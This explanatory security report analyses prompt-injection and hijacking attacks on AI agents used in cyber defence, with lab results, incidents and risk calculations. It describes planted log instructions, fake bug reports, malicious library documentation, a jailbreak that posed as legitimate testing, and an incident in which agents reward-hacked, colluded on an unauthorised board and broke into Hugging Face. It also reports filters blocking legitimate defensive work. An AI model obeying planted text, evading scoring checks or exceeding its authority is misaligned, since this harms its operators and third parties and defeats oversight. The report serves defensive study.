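Pasquini and colleagues also tried ten standard injection phrases, three times each, against the combination that had been easiest to attack. None worked, and the agent identified the text as malicious in 53.6% of cases. GPT-4.1 was somewhat harder to fool than GPT-4o, but even with the more careful agent design it accepted the harmful repair in 82.2% of trials.

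AIOpsShield, a defence against this kind of hijacking, removes outsiders' text before the agent reads it. During setup, a program enters a unique marker into every form and field it can find, then searches the telemetry to see where the marker appears. It uses the results to build templates that identify the telemetry fields an outsider can fill. While the system is running, AIOpsShield replaces each value in those fields with a neutral label, such as "User 12". The same value always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one user caused fifty errors. Engineers can still read the original text.

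AIOpsShield stopped every attack in the tests. When there was no attack, the agent solved 17 of 36 repair tasks with the defence and 18 without it. The defence could still miss fields not identified during setup, or text with no regular structure. It also does not protect against hostile text that arrives by another route, such as a compromised tool.

The researchers argue that the attack would also work in a SOC, although they did not test one. Their defence may be less useful there, because an agent investigating an attack often needs to know what a stranger typed, while an agent looking for a broken server rarely does. If Pellworth removed the body of a suspicious email, the agent would have little left to judge. As a partial remedy, a conventional detector could read the original field and give the agent only a result, such as a match with a known database attack. The detector would miss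 new kinds of attack, but instructions hidden in the text couldn't hijack it because it can't follow them.

### Filters that miss hostile text in logs

A less drastic defence is a guardrail, a filter that checks what goes into a model or comes out of it. Shah and Pasquini's team both tested commercial and open-source filters on their planted text:

| Filter | Experiment | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
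| Microsoft Azure Prompt Shield | LogJack | 1 of 32 |
| Google Cloud Model Armor | LogJack | 0 of 32 |
| ProtectAI's open-source classifier | LogJack | 1 of 32 |
| Microsoft Prompt Shields | AI Oops | 0% |
| Meta Prompt Guard 2 | AI Oops | 0% |
| DataSentinel | AI Oops | 15% |

Amazon's Bedrock guardrail did not inspect the results of tool calls, so it never checked the logs. The one record that Microsoft's filter caught in LogJack contained an obvious override phrase.

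Shah reports that the filters caught the same planted text when it appeared without the surrounding log entry. Developers train these filters largely on direct commands to a model, but logs are full of error messages and technical advice, so a planted repair instruction looks normal there. The filters may have missed it for the same reason that the agents obeyed it. Adding a filter to an agent may therefore protect it less than the filter's performance on other attacks suggests.

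Checking the agent's proposed command is more promising, because a command that grants new access or downloads a program is recognisable no matter how the attacker worded the log. But Shah reports only partial success with this approach. Checking commands also doesn't help when the harmful action is one the agent performs routinely, such as closing an alert.

### Fake error reports sent to real companies

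In June 2026, the security company Tenet Security moved from test systems to real ones. *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes an attack the company calls agentjacking, which works through Sentry, a service that collects error reports from programs. Websites that use Sentry include a public key in their code so that visitors' browsers can report errors. The key gives no access to existing reports, but anyone can copy it and use it to send false reports.

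The attacker's report contains a section that looks like Sentry's own advice on fixing an error. When a developer asks a coding agent to deal with the unresolved errors, the agent retrieves the report through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect agents to outside tools, and follows the advice. This runs the attacker's program on the developer's machine with the developer's permissions. The attacker could then steal passwords and keys, including those for the CI/CD pipeline.

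*New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the attack succeeded in 85% of tests across popular agents including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Tenet also found 2,388 organisations with exposed keys that would accept false reports. Hackread's *Agentjacking* adds that agents at more than 100 organisations ran Tenet's harmless test program, including one at a technology company worth about $250 billion.

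An exposed key is dangerous only if the organisation also has an agent that reads Sentry reports and can run programs. The organisations whose agents ran the test program made up only about 4% of the 2,388, if they were all among them. This 4% is not the attack's success rate, because many of the others may have had no such agent. The test does show that the attack can work outside a laboratory. CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New “Agentjacking” Attack* reports that it was unclear whether any real attacker had used it.

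The agents ran the program even when their instructions told them to ignore untrusted data. A short instruction stopped nearly all the attacks in LogJack, but it ruled out repairs altogether. Tenet's instruction instead required the agents to recognise which data to distrust, and the false report looked like legitimate advice from Sentry.

Tenet reported the problem to Sentry on 3 June. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* says that Sentry called the underlying problem "technically not defensible" and added a filter for one specific piece of text. Sentry's position has some merit because its service has to accept reports from strangers' browsers. TechSpective (2026) notes that Cloudflare and Datadog also issue similar public keys.

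Tenet sells security for AI agents, and its claim that existing controls do not catch the attack is too broad. Firewalls and malware scanners may well not flag a developer's agent downloading a program, but requiring approval before new software runs, or limiting what the agent's machine can reach, could still stop the attack or reduce the damage. Some agents' work includes running the code they inspect, which gives an attacker another way in.

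### What laboratory rates mean for a working SOC

These percentages don't measure the chance that an attacker will take over Pellworth's agent. Several of the models are old, and newer ones can be much more resistant. For example, the Trajectory Labs attacks all failed against recent Claude models with Claude Code's safeguards on. Tenet's 85% combines results from several products, so it gives no separate rate for Claude Code to compare with those tests. A SOC may use a small, cheap model to process thousands of alerts a day, so the GPT-4o mini results may be more relevant than the model's age suggests.

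Agents in laboratory tests often have broader powers than deployed agents, and their defenders are often unprepared. But most laboratory attackers send a fixed set of messages, while real attackers can keep trying. Shahriar and colleagues found that most published attacks on agents work without inside knowledge of the model.

The AI Oops experiment shows how much repetition can matter. On the test shopping site, the program's average hit rate was about 5.5%, or roughly one tainted record for every 18 requests. The attack still succeeded in 92% of trials on that site, because the program sent so many requests. If each request had an independent 5.5% chance of leaving its text in the telemetry, 50 requests would have a

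$$1 - (1 - 0.055)^{50} \approx 94\%$$

chance of leaving it there at least once.

The same calculation applies to the model's resistance. If each planted message has a chance $p$ of working, at least one of $n$ independent attempts works with probability $1-(1-p)^n$:

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
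| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Sonnet's result of zero in 160 trials is compatible with a true rate as high as 2.3%, so it does not rule out the table's middle row. The table overstates the danger if the attacker repeats one message, because a model that resists it once will probably resist it again. Its figures assume that each attempt differs enough from the others to give the attacker a fresh chance.

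The table also assumes that nobody responds to the failed attempts. Suppose each attempt has a chance $p$ of hijacking the agent and a separate chance $d$ of making it notice the attack, and that Pellworth blocks the attacker as soon as the agent notices. The attacker then succeeds before being blocked with probability

$$\frac{p}{p+d}.$$

With Opus 4.6's rates in LogJack, where $p$ is 8.8% and $d$ is 80%, the attacker's chance of success is about 10%, however many attempts they planned. If Pellworth ignored the agent's suspicions, ten attempts would give the attacker a 60% chance. Llama never noticed an attack, so blocking on suspicion would not protect an agent built on it.

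Blocking one network address may not stop an attacker who can switch to another, so the real benefit would be smaller. The benefit also depends on the agent's warnings reaching someone who can act on them. Pellworth should send these warnings straight to an analyst and prevent the agent from closing them, since the next planted message might contain an instruction to do so.

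## Hijacking agents that test software for flaws

Pellworth's developers want to use a calendar library that volunteers publish online. Before they do, one of them asks a coding agent to check it for vulnerabilities. The agent reads the library's code and documentation, builds the library, runs its tests, and may write a small program to confirm a suspected flaw.

Outsiders wrote nearly everything that an agent testing software for flaws reads. AIOpsShield protects an agent that repairs servers by removing outsiders' text from the logs, but an agent reviewing code has to judge what outsiders wrote. In LogJack, telling agents not to act stopped most attacks, but an agent that cannot run anything will often struggle to tell a real flaw from a suspected one.

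Penetration testing, in which a company has its own systems attacked to find their weaknesses, exposes an agent to hijacking even more directly. The agent connects to the server under test, and whoever controls that server chooses what the agent receives from it.

### The confused deputy

Programmers called this kind of failure a "confused deputy" long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that turns source code into a form the machine can run, kept statistics on how customers used it. The engineers let the compiler write to the system folder that held the statistics file so that it could save them. The company's billing records were in the same folder.

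Customers could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging notes, and one customer named the billing file. The customer had no permission to write there, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records with its notes.

Hardy found no faulty line of code. The compiler had authority from two sources, the company and the customer, and no way to specify which it was using for a given request. His solution was a capability, a kind of ticket that identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. A customer would have needed a ticket for the billing file to send the notes there.

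Pellworth's coding agent is a similar deputy. A developer lends it her access to files and keys, and the library's author supplies text that can influence how it uses them. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025. The article argues that engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy but may never completely prevent prompt injection. Neither the developer's request nor the library's text comes with proof of the authority behind it.

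The software around the model can still apply Hardy's idea. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between two developers: when a model processes material from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Pellworth would not give the library's author the keys to its servers, so the agent should not hold those keys while it reads the library.

### Hacking the AI hackers

*Cybersecurity AI: Hacking the AI Hackers via Prompt Injection* (Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning, 2025) presents an early demonstration of an attack on a security agent. The researchers attacked CAI, an open-source framework for agents that find and exploit weaknesses in other systems.

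In the researchers' main example, the agent visited a web server and saw nothing unusual. It then downloaded a page containing a fake system message that reported a vulnerability, with an encoded command attached. The agent announced that it had found a vulnerability, decoded the command and prepared to run it. This took less than 20 seconds. The researchers stopped the command before it ran, but it would have given the attacker control of the tester's own machine.

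A penetration tester is supposed to find and exploit weaknesses, so the trap looked like a successful attack. CAI had labelled the server's reply as data. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning suspect that this label made the model trust the reply more, but confirming this would require comparing results with and without the label.

The attack succeeded in 128 of 140 attempts, ten for each of 14 variants. Successful attempts took 20.1 seconds on average. Success rates ranged from 70% to 100% depending on how the attack disguised its command. One variant made the agent send its settings, including an access key, to the attacker.

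The researchers then built a defence with four layers. The first runs the agent in an isolated container, which limits what a hijacked agent can reach. The second searches downloaded pages for signs of injection and labels them as data. The third stops the agent from saving scripts that decode and run hidden commands. The fourth checks the agent's inputs and outputs using fixed patterns and AI. With the defence on, none of the 140 attempts succeeded, and the checks added an average delay of about 12 milliseconds.

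### How much a perfect score shows

Zero successes in 140 independent attempts would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%. But these were 14 attacks repeated ten times, and a filter that recognises a phrase once will recognise it every time. The effective sample is therefore closer to 14, which allows a rate of up to

$$1 - 0.05^{1/14} \approx 19\%.$$

Even that assumes that the 14 attacks are a fair sample of what attackers will try next, and that the researchers did not design the defence around them. But one of the defence's rules looks for a phrase that appears in the researchers' own attacks.

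CAI already had guardrails when the researchers began, and every variant got past them. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning acknowledge that their own defence is fragile too, because each new model capability could open a way around it. David C similarly warns that an attacker can endlessly reword a message to get past filters that block known phrases. The container does not have this weakness, but the 0% result covers the whole defence, so it does not show how much each layer contributed.

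A better test hides some attacks from the people who build the defence. Apollo Research tested the classifier that approves commands in Claude Code this way. It gave Anthropic one set of successful attacks to learn from, then tested the strengthened classifier on a second set that Anthropic never received. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Apollo wrote both sets, so a different attacker might still get past the new classifier more often.

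### Friendly Fire

On 8 July 2026, the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, published an attack called Friendly Fire, which turns an ordinary code review against the person who asked for it. Its researchers Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov added a few files to a copy of geopy, a Python library for looking up map coordinates, then asked an agent to test the modified copy for security flaws.

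The altered documentation recommended a security checker that came with the library. The checker appeared to run common analysis tools, but it also started the attacker's program, which the researchers had disguised as a harmless tool. The agent read the recommendation, inspected the files, judged them safe and ran the program without asking the user. This gave the attacker remote code execution on the machine used to check the library.

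The researchers tested two products in modes that let software approve many commands in the user's place:

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Models | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
| Product versions | 2.1.116, 2.1.196, 2.1.198, 2.1.199 | 0.142.4 |
| Approval mode | Auto mode | Auto-review |

Both were standard installations with no plugins or special settings. In *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks*, Poireault (2026) notes that the attack needs only the access that the agent needs for its legitimate work.

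Khlaaf and Milanov wrote the attack for Sonnet 4.6, but it also worked unchanged on the other two Claude models and on OpenAI's. Pellworth therefore could not rely on a second vendor's agent to catch what the first missed.

In some runs, Sonnet 5 noticed that the added files did not belong to the original library, and Opus 4.8 noticed that the program did not match its supposed source code. Both ran the program anyway, much as Gemini had run most of a suspicious command in LogJack. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether the library contained planted instructions, neither found any.

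Agents do catch cruder hijacking attempts. According to the AI Now Institute, Claude Code stopped when the maintainer of another library planted an order to delete code, and in February 2026 an AI code reviewer refused to follow instructions planted in a real attack.

The researchers say they repeated Friendly Fire "numerous times, with success", which shows that the attack can work, but they do not give a success rate. They stopped once their program had run and did not try to escape from a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach), gain administrator rights or move to other machines. The Hacker News reports that the program ran directly on the host machine, with no sandbox, and that no real attacker was known to have used the technique.

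This attack could also fool a person, since a developer who reads that a project has its own security checker may well run it. The agent had permission to run programs, and running a checker was a reasonable way to do its job, but it was wrong to trust this one. Even a model that perfectly separated instructions from data would have to recognise disguised malware, which conventional security products have never done reliably.

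### What the vendors did next

The AI Now Institute informed both vendors, although the attack fell outside their disclosure policies. ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against you* reports that neither vendor answered its request for comment before publication.

Both approval modes were optional in July. In August, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans, the opposite of AI Now's advice. Anthropic's article about the change does not mention Friendly Fire and relies partly on the Trajectory Labs evaluation, in which every attack on auto mode failed. But the attacks the article describes were aimed at outcomes such as leaked data, fraud and credential phishing, so the result may not apply to a program disguised as a security checker.

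Anthropic also describes a check that scans files and web pages for planted instructions and warns the model about them. The check might not have caught Friendly Fire, whose documentation contained only an ordinary-looking recommendation. Anthropic writes that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, agreed that the classifier was better than asking people to approve every action. But he pointed out that it had missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, and he asked for more independent tests. He also described a hypothetical attack, closely resembling Friendly Fire, in which a library's instructions for running its tests include fetching a second, malicious package. He doubted that any version of auto mode could stop it.

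On 26 August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on Claude Opus 5 in auto mode. It led Claude Code to download an archive and run a program that quietly loaded the attacker's code from the archive. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that the main version worked in three of five runs. Another version worked in three of five runs in one configuration and four of five in another. Three successes in five runs are compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 95%. Even 15% is far above the zero that Trajectory Labs had measured for the same model, but both results can be right because the attacks were different.

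In a few runs, Claude detected the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command. Willison later accepted a reader's point that the attack was not a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed a planted instruction. He called it a "confused environment" attack, in which the files and programs around the agent do the damage.

In Codex, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the main agent works inside a sandbox, and a separate reviewer agent judges its requests to act outside it. In OpenAI's internal use, the reviewer approved 99.1% of those requests. In artificial tests, it caught 90.3% of cases in which an agent went too far on its own, and Claw Times reports that OpenAI's figure for prompt injections was 99.3%. Trajectory Labs' attacks nevertheless got past Auto-review more often than one would expect from that figure. The two tests measured different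 things, but the gap is another reason not to judge a defence only by its maker's tests.

OpenAI has since changed Auto-review. *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (Vaughan, 2026) describes safer defaults that OpenAI introduced on 5 August for models with strong cybersecurity skills. These defaults do not appear to be a response to Friendly Fire. The article also reports that OpenAI's cybersecurity filters had been interrupting legitimate defensive work, such as assessing a known flaw in a library. Stricter filters may stop more attacks, but they can also block this kind of work.

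In a reply to Friendly Fire, Vaughan (2026) argues that Codex's defaults reduce the risk without removing it, because the reviewer is itself a model that can misjudge a request. He suggests a fixed rule that prevents the agent from running any script in the library under review. Persuasive documentation could not override this rule, but the rule could also prevent the agent from running the library's own tests.

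In September, The Information's *Same Flaw Found in Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot* covered new warnings about four vendors' coding agents, showing that the problem had persisted.

### From "unfixable" to "unfit"

The AI Now Institute draws a much broader conclusion than that one attack works. Its policy brief makes the following argument:

1. Language models cannot distinguish untrusted data from safe instructions.
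2. This limitation comes from their architecture, so nobody can fix it in the model.
3. Agents built on these models are therefore not fit for safety-critical and national security work, including cyber defence.

The first claim is right about the architecture but too strong about behaviour, because models often keep data and instructions apart. In LogJack, Sonnet 4.6 never ran the exact planted command, although Llama usually did. "Cannot reliably distinguish" would fit the evidence better, and that unreliability would still be a serious weakness in a security tool.

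There is wider agreement that the weakness will not disappear. David C traces it to the way language models process text, as do Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning. Roey Eliyahu, who runs Salt Security, told ITPro that an attack that works unchanged across two vendors and several models reveals a structural property, not a software bug. Friendly Fire supports this, although four models from two companies cannot show what later models will do. Even if nobody can eliminate the weakness, developers may be able to make it much rarer.

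The "unfit" conclusion also depends on the premise that nothing outside the model can reduce the remaining risk to a tolerable level. The AI Now Institute argues for this premise, citing two vulnerabilities in Claude Code's own sandbox. It also expects people who approve commands all day to stop paying attention, and says that stricter limits take away the automation organisations wanted.

Testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands, which supports AI Now's view that human approval is a weak safeguard. Anthropic responds to this weakness by using a classifier to decide instead, while AI Now advises against using the agent.

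AI Now's arguments show that each safeguard can fail, but not how much risk is left when several work together. The answer also depends on what a failure would cost. Suppose a malicious library hijacks Pellworth's reviewing agent once a year. If the agent runs on a developer's laptop with keys to the company's servers, the attack costs $2 million. If it runs on an isolated machine without keys, Pellworth spends $1,000 on rebuilding the machine. Suppose the attacker also breaks out of the isolation 1% of the time and then causes the full $2 million in damage. The expected annual loss is

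$$\$1{,}000 + 0.01 \times \$2{,}000{,}000 = \$21{,}000.$$

If the agent finds flaws that would otherwise have cost $100,000 a year, Pellworth should use it on the isolated machine but not on the laptop. At a chemical plant using the same agent with the same isolation, a breakout could cause an accident costing $5 billion. The expected loss would be about $50 million a year, so the plant should not use the agent. These figures are illustrative, but they show that the same unfixable model can be acceptable in one place and unacceptable in another. David C similarly concludes that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model.

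"Critical infrastructure" is also too broad a category for this decision. An agent that reviews a power company's billing software on a separate machine is much less dangerous than one that can send commands to the company's generators. Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI told ITPro that Friendly Fire should not rule out AI for defensive security work.

AI Now's detailed recommendation is more precise than its headline but still broad. It advises against letting any agent read untrusted data if the agent can run arbitrary code or reach security-critical systems, which is a sensible warning about the setup in Friendly Fire. But it would also rule out agents whose output informs security decisions, even one that can only read a library and report possible flaws to an engineer.

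Planted text could make such an agent invent a flaw or overlook one. If the agent overlooked a flaw, Pellworth would be no worse off than without the review, as long as nobody skipped another check because the agent had found nothing. This condition matters because the analysts in Bono's trial missed many more malicious emails when an agent had cleared them.

Going without these agents also has risks. Outside firms have confirmed thousands of flaws that Claude models found in open-source code, although the AI Now Institute calls claims about AI's offensive abilities unsubstantiated. Attackers with similar models could find many of the same flaws. Defenders benefit less than the number of confirmed flaws suggests, because maintainers had patched only a small share of them by November.

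AI Now's conclusion is most convincing for an agent that reads strangers' code, runs programs, and can reach equipment whose failure could kill people. Before using such an agent, an operator would need to know how often an attack like Friendly Fire succeeds and how often the isolation fails, but AI Now did not measure either rate in its test.

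## Automated attacks on defensive systems

In weaponised automation, software carries out an attack on defenders, using either the attackers' own software or the defenders'. Attackers who use their own can reach more targets, try more often against each one, and make enough noise to exhaust the people defending it. They can do this with old techniques, even against a company that uses no AI. Friendly Fire needed one altered library, but an attacker with agents could prepare a different trap for every company that uses the library, or send Pellworth a new one every hour until something worked.

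### More targets

Small companies used to have some protection because a tailored attack on them cost more than it would bring in. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that agents remove this protection. Skilled attackers are scarce, so they have concentrated on a few valuable victims or used generic tools against everyone else. An agent can adapt an attack to each victim at little extra cost, and an attacker who tries thousands of companies can fail against nearly all of them and still profit.

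Suppose, for illustration, that a break-in at a company like Pellworth is worth $20,000 to a criminal. A human specialist spends $5,000 per attempt and succeeds one time in ten, so each success costs an average of $50,000 and the attack isn't worth trying. An agent is much worse at breaking in, succeeding one time in 200, but it spends only $5 per attempt. Each success therefore costs an average of $1,000, leaving the criminal a $19,000 profit.

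Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a criminal who downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and used software to search them for passwords and keys that developers had left inside. Keys from this search and a similar one on GitHub, a site where developers share code, enabled most of the criminal's confirmed break-ins.

### More attempts on one target

Repeated attempts help an attacker get a disguised attack past a defensive system, just as they help an attacker plant instructions in logs. If Pellworth's triage agent has a 1% chance of closing each disguised variant of an attack as harmless, an attacker who tries 300 independent variants has about a 95% chance of getting at least one through.

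But the variants may not be independent. Perhaps there is a 10% chance that the agent has a blind spot for this kind of attack. If it does, each variant gets through 10% of the time, and if it doesn't, none ever will. A single variant still has a 1% chance overall, but the chance that at least one of 300 gets through is only 10%, because after the first few dozen the rest add almost nothing.

Failed attempts can also lead defenders to block an attacker before one succeeds. Attackers can avoid that risk by testing their malware privately. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking espionage group, which it links to Midnight Blizzard, whose agents checked whether security products detected its malware. If one did, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected, and only then prepared it for use against victims. If each variant had a 1% chance of evading detection, an attacker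 would need about 100 private attempts on average, and the victim would see only the version that worked.

Anthropic concludes that capable attackers can now get around new detections faster than defenders write them, "at least in theory". Practicing an attack works best against products that anyone can buy. An attacker can install the same antivirus program that Pellworth uses, but would find it much harder to copy a triage agent that consults the staff calendar and ninety days of the company's logins.

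### Flooding the analysts

An attacker can also leave the detectors alone and use up the analysts' time. At about seven minutes an alert, Pellworth's eight analysts could read roughly 400 alerts a day if they did nothing else. Suppose the company normally gets 400 real alerts, meaning ones that no attacker raised as a distraction. An attacker then triggers 4,000 decoys that look just like them. If the analysts choose at random, each real alert has a

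$$\frac{400}{400 + 4{,}000} \approx 9\%$$

chance of being read that day. A break-in that sets off one alert will probably go unseen. If it sets off five, the chance that an analyst reads at least one rises to about 38%, so independent detectors help even when nobody can read everything they report.

Decoys made in bulk often share a source or a pattern, so software can group them. If grouping removes 90% of the decoys and wrongly discards 5% of the real alerts, each real alert's chance of being read rises to about 49%. An elevenfold jump in alerts is also a warning, although it doesn't show analysts where to look.

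A triage agent could read all 4,400 alerts, including the 4,000 decoys. But if it passed 5% of the decoys to the analysts, those 200 alerts would take up half of their day. Each decoy could also carry planted instructions, giving the attacker 4,000 chances to hijack the agent.

There is little evidence that attackers deliberately use agents to flood defensive systems with noise. Much of the noise in the incidents below may have come from agents that tried many things and failed at most of them.

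### The hackerbot-claw campaign

In February 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw began attacking the CI/CD pipelines of open-source projects. Its profile described it as an "autonomous security research agent" running on Claude Opus 4.5. Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, identifies seven targets, including projects from Microsoft and Datadog. Two of the targets were security scanners: Trivy, which looks for known vulnerabilities, and a Datadog tool that checks the settings of cloud systems.

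Most of the attacks exploited the same mistake. Many projects test every pull request automatically, and some run those tests with the project's own keys. If the pipeline also runs code from the pull request, or treats text in it as a command, a stranger can use the keys by submitting a pull request. Such a pipeline is a confused deputy, like the Tymshare compiler that overwrote the billing file.

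The attacker tried six times in 18 hours to break into awesome-go, a popular list of software written in the Go language. Sharma reports that the first four attempts failed and the last two succeeded, with the final one stealing a key that allowed changes to the project. In *Hackerbot-Claw*, Cohen (2026) interprets the first four as quick probes to see how the pipeline responded. Either way, the later attempts built on the earlier ones, so they were probably more likely to succeed.

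The attack on Trivy did the most damage. On 28 February, Trivy's pipeline ran code from the attacker's pull request and exposed a key with broad powers over the projects of Aqua Security, which makes Trivy. According to Sharma, the attacker used the key 19 minutes later to write directly to the Trivy project. By Cohen's count, the attacker took under 45 minutes altogether to make the project private, delete 97 releases and publish a tampered Trivy extension for a code editor.

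The extension started any AI coding agents it found on a developer's machine, turned off their approval requests and told them to collect passwords and keys. Cohen found no public trace of the uploads that one version was designed to make, but the other version could have sent data elsewhere. In March, attackers also published a malicious release of the scanner itself.

One target used Claude Code to review pull requests. The attacker replaced the project instructions file, which the reviewer reads at startup, with a version containing orders to deface a page, commit the change and post a false approval. The reviewer, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, identified the attack within 82 seconds and warned the maintainers. Twelve minutes later, the attacker tried again with the orders rewritten as ordinary project policy, and the reviewer refused those too.

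Two refusals are weak evidence of how often this model would resist such an attack, since an attack that succeeds 78% of the time would still fail twice in a row about one time in twenty. Sharma points out that the reviewer could read and comment on pull requests but not change files, so a hijacked reviewer could not have defaced the page. It could still have posted the false approval, which might have persuaded a maintainer to accept the change.

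Sharma first says the attacker got code to run in "at least 4 out of 7" targets, then says at least six. Six would mean every target except the one with the AI reviewer. Sharma infers success against the Microsoft project from a step that took more than two minutes instead of a fraction of a second, but Cohen considers it unconfirmed, so four is the safer figure.

The bot's autonomy is also uncertain, because the claim rests largely on the account's own description. The attacker submitted the first change to one copied project 11 seconds after copying it. This suggests automation but not necessarily an agent, since an ordinary script with prepared changes could do the same. Cohen calls autonomous operation highly likely in his summary, but his detailed assessment is that a person chose the targets and strategy and used a language model "as an execution layer". He cites ten manually started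 runs, activity concentrated in two periods of the day, and a decision to update the public profile less often after the Trivy attack.

### Espionage and theft with agents

One case is better documented because the model's developer could see what the agents did. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

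The operators first had to jailbreak Claude. They told it they worked for security companies running legitimate tests, and their software divided the operation into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Groups of agents then mapped the victims' networks, found and exploited flaws, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data they took. At their peak, the agents made several requests a second.

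Anthropic estimates from the pace and pattern of activity that AI did 80% to 90% of the campaign's tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. People still made the most important decisions, such as whether to move from scanning to a break-in and what data to take.

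Claude also made things up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Zhuo and colleagues reply in effect that such errors matter little to a criminal who attacks thousands of companies for profit. Both can be right, because errors matter more to a spy who needs one particular document and can't switch to another target.

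Anthropic's later cases, from December 2025 to August 2026, include less experienced attackers. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes two Chinese undergraduates whose agents found more than a dozen possible new vulnerabilities in a month. In a breach linked to the criminal group ShinyHunters, attackers used agents for nearly all of the work and took more than 2,100 sets of access tokens, belonging to over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours. In another case, attackers went from one stolen developer key to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

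Anthropic also studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that how well attackers coordinated their AI was now a better indicator of high risk than their technical skill. All this evidence comes from one vendor, which sees only what people do with its own models. Anthropic says it chose the most notable cases for its 2026 report, so they don't show what a typical attack looks like.

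### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, without instructions from any criminal or government. OpenAI had been using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had started tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents communicated on an unauthorised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated with help from the safety organisation Redwood Research.

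Many of the agents had impossible tasks because nobody could exploit the flaws they were given. Within hours, they worked out how to generate the answers without doing the tasks. But they believed that the scoring system would check their records and reject answers obtained this way, so they looked for ways to fool it. They hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face that would show how the scoring worked. OpenAI had not actually implemented the check they were trying to evade.

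| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | An agent with an impossible task starts the main message board |
| 10 July | Another agent finds working Hugging Face credentials exposed online |
| 11 July, early morning | The same agent finds a way to obtain private data by uploading a malicious dataset |
| 11 July, afternoon | A third agent achieves remote code execution, and others begin to move through Hugging Face's systems |
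| 12 July | Many agents' runs end and activity falls |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the remaining access |

METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, and found that more than 90% quickly joined in. They recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but thought it would help the group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) attributes only about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol. Most came from a single internal model, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as a research prototype not intended for release. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which may help explain why so many agents joined.

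This case is hard to classify. Hundreds of agents worked towards a shared aim for days, so it was more than one faulty action. Nobody had hijacked them, since no outsider planted the idea of attacking Hugging Face. The software carried out a real attack on a defended company, but it belonged to neither an outside attacker nor the victim. Whether this counts as weaponised automation depends on whether the term covers only what the software did or also requires a person who meant to use it as a weapon.

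The distinction mattered little to Hugging Face during the attack, but it affects how to prevent another. A criminal may give up when an attack becomes too expensive or the risk of prison too high. These agents had no profit to protect and spent days trying to evade a check that did not exist. Prevention therefore depends mainly on the company running the agents, which has to contain them and notice when they stop doing their assigned work.

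Hugging Face relied heavily on AI for its defence. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that a language model triaging telemetry connected the signals that revealed the break-in. According to Fortune (2026), the attackers took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. Other models analysed the record of the attack in hours instead of days and separated the real damage from what Hugging Face calls "decoy activity". The company does not say whether the attacking agents created decoys on purpose, but the failed actions alone gave the defenders far more to sort through.

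Hugging Face first tried commercial models for this analysis, but their guardrails blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The company switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines. It also changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The agents had moved through its systems over a weekend, so the response may have been slower than the detection.

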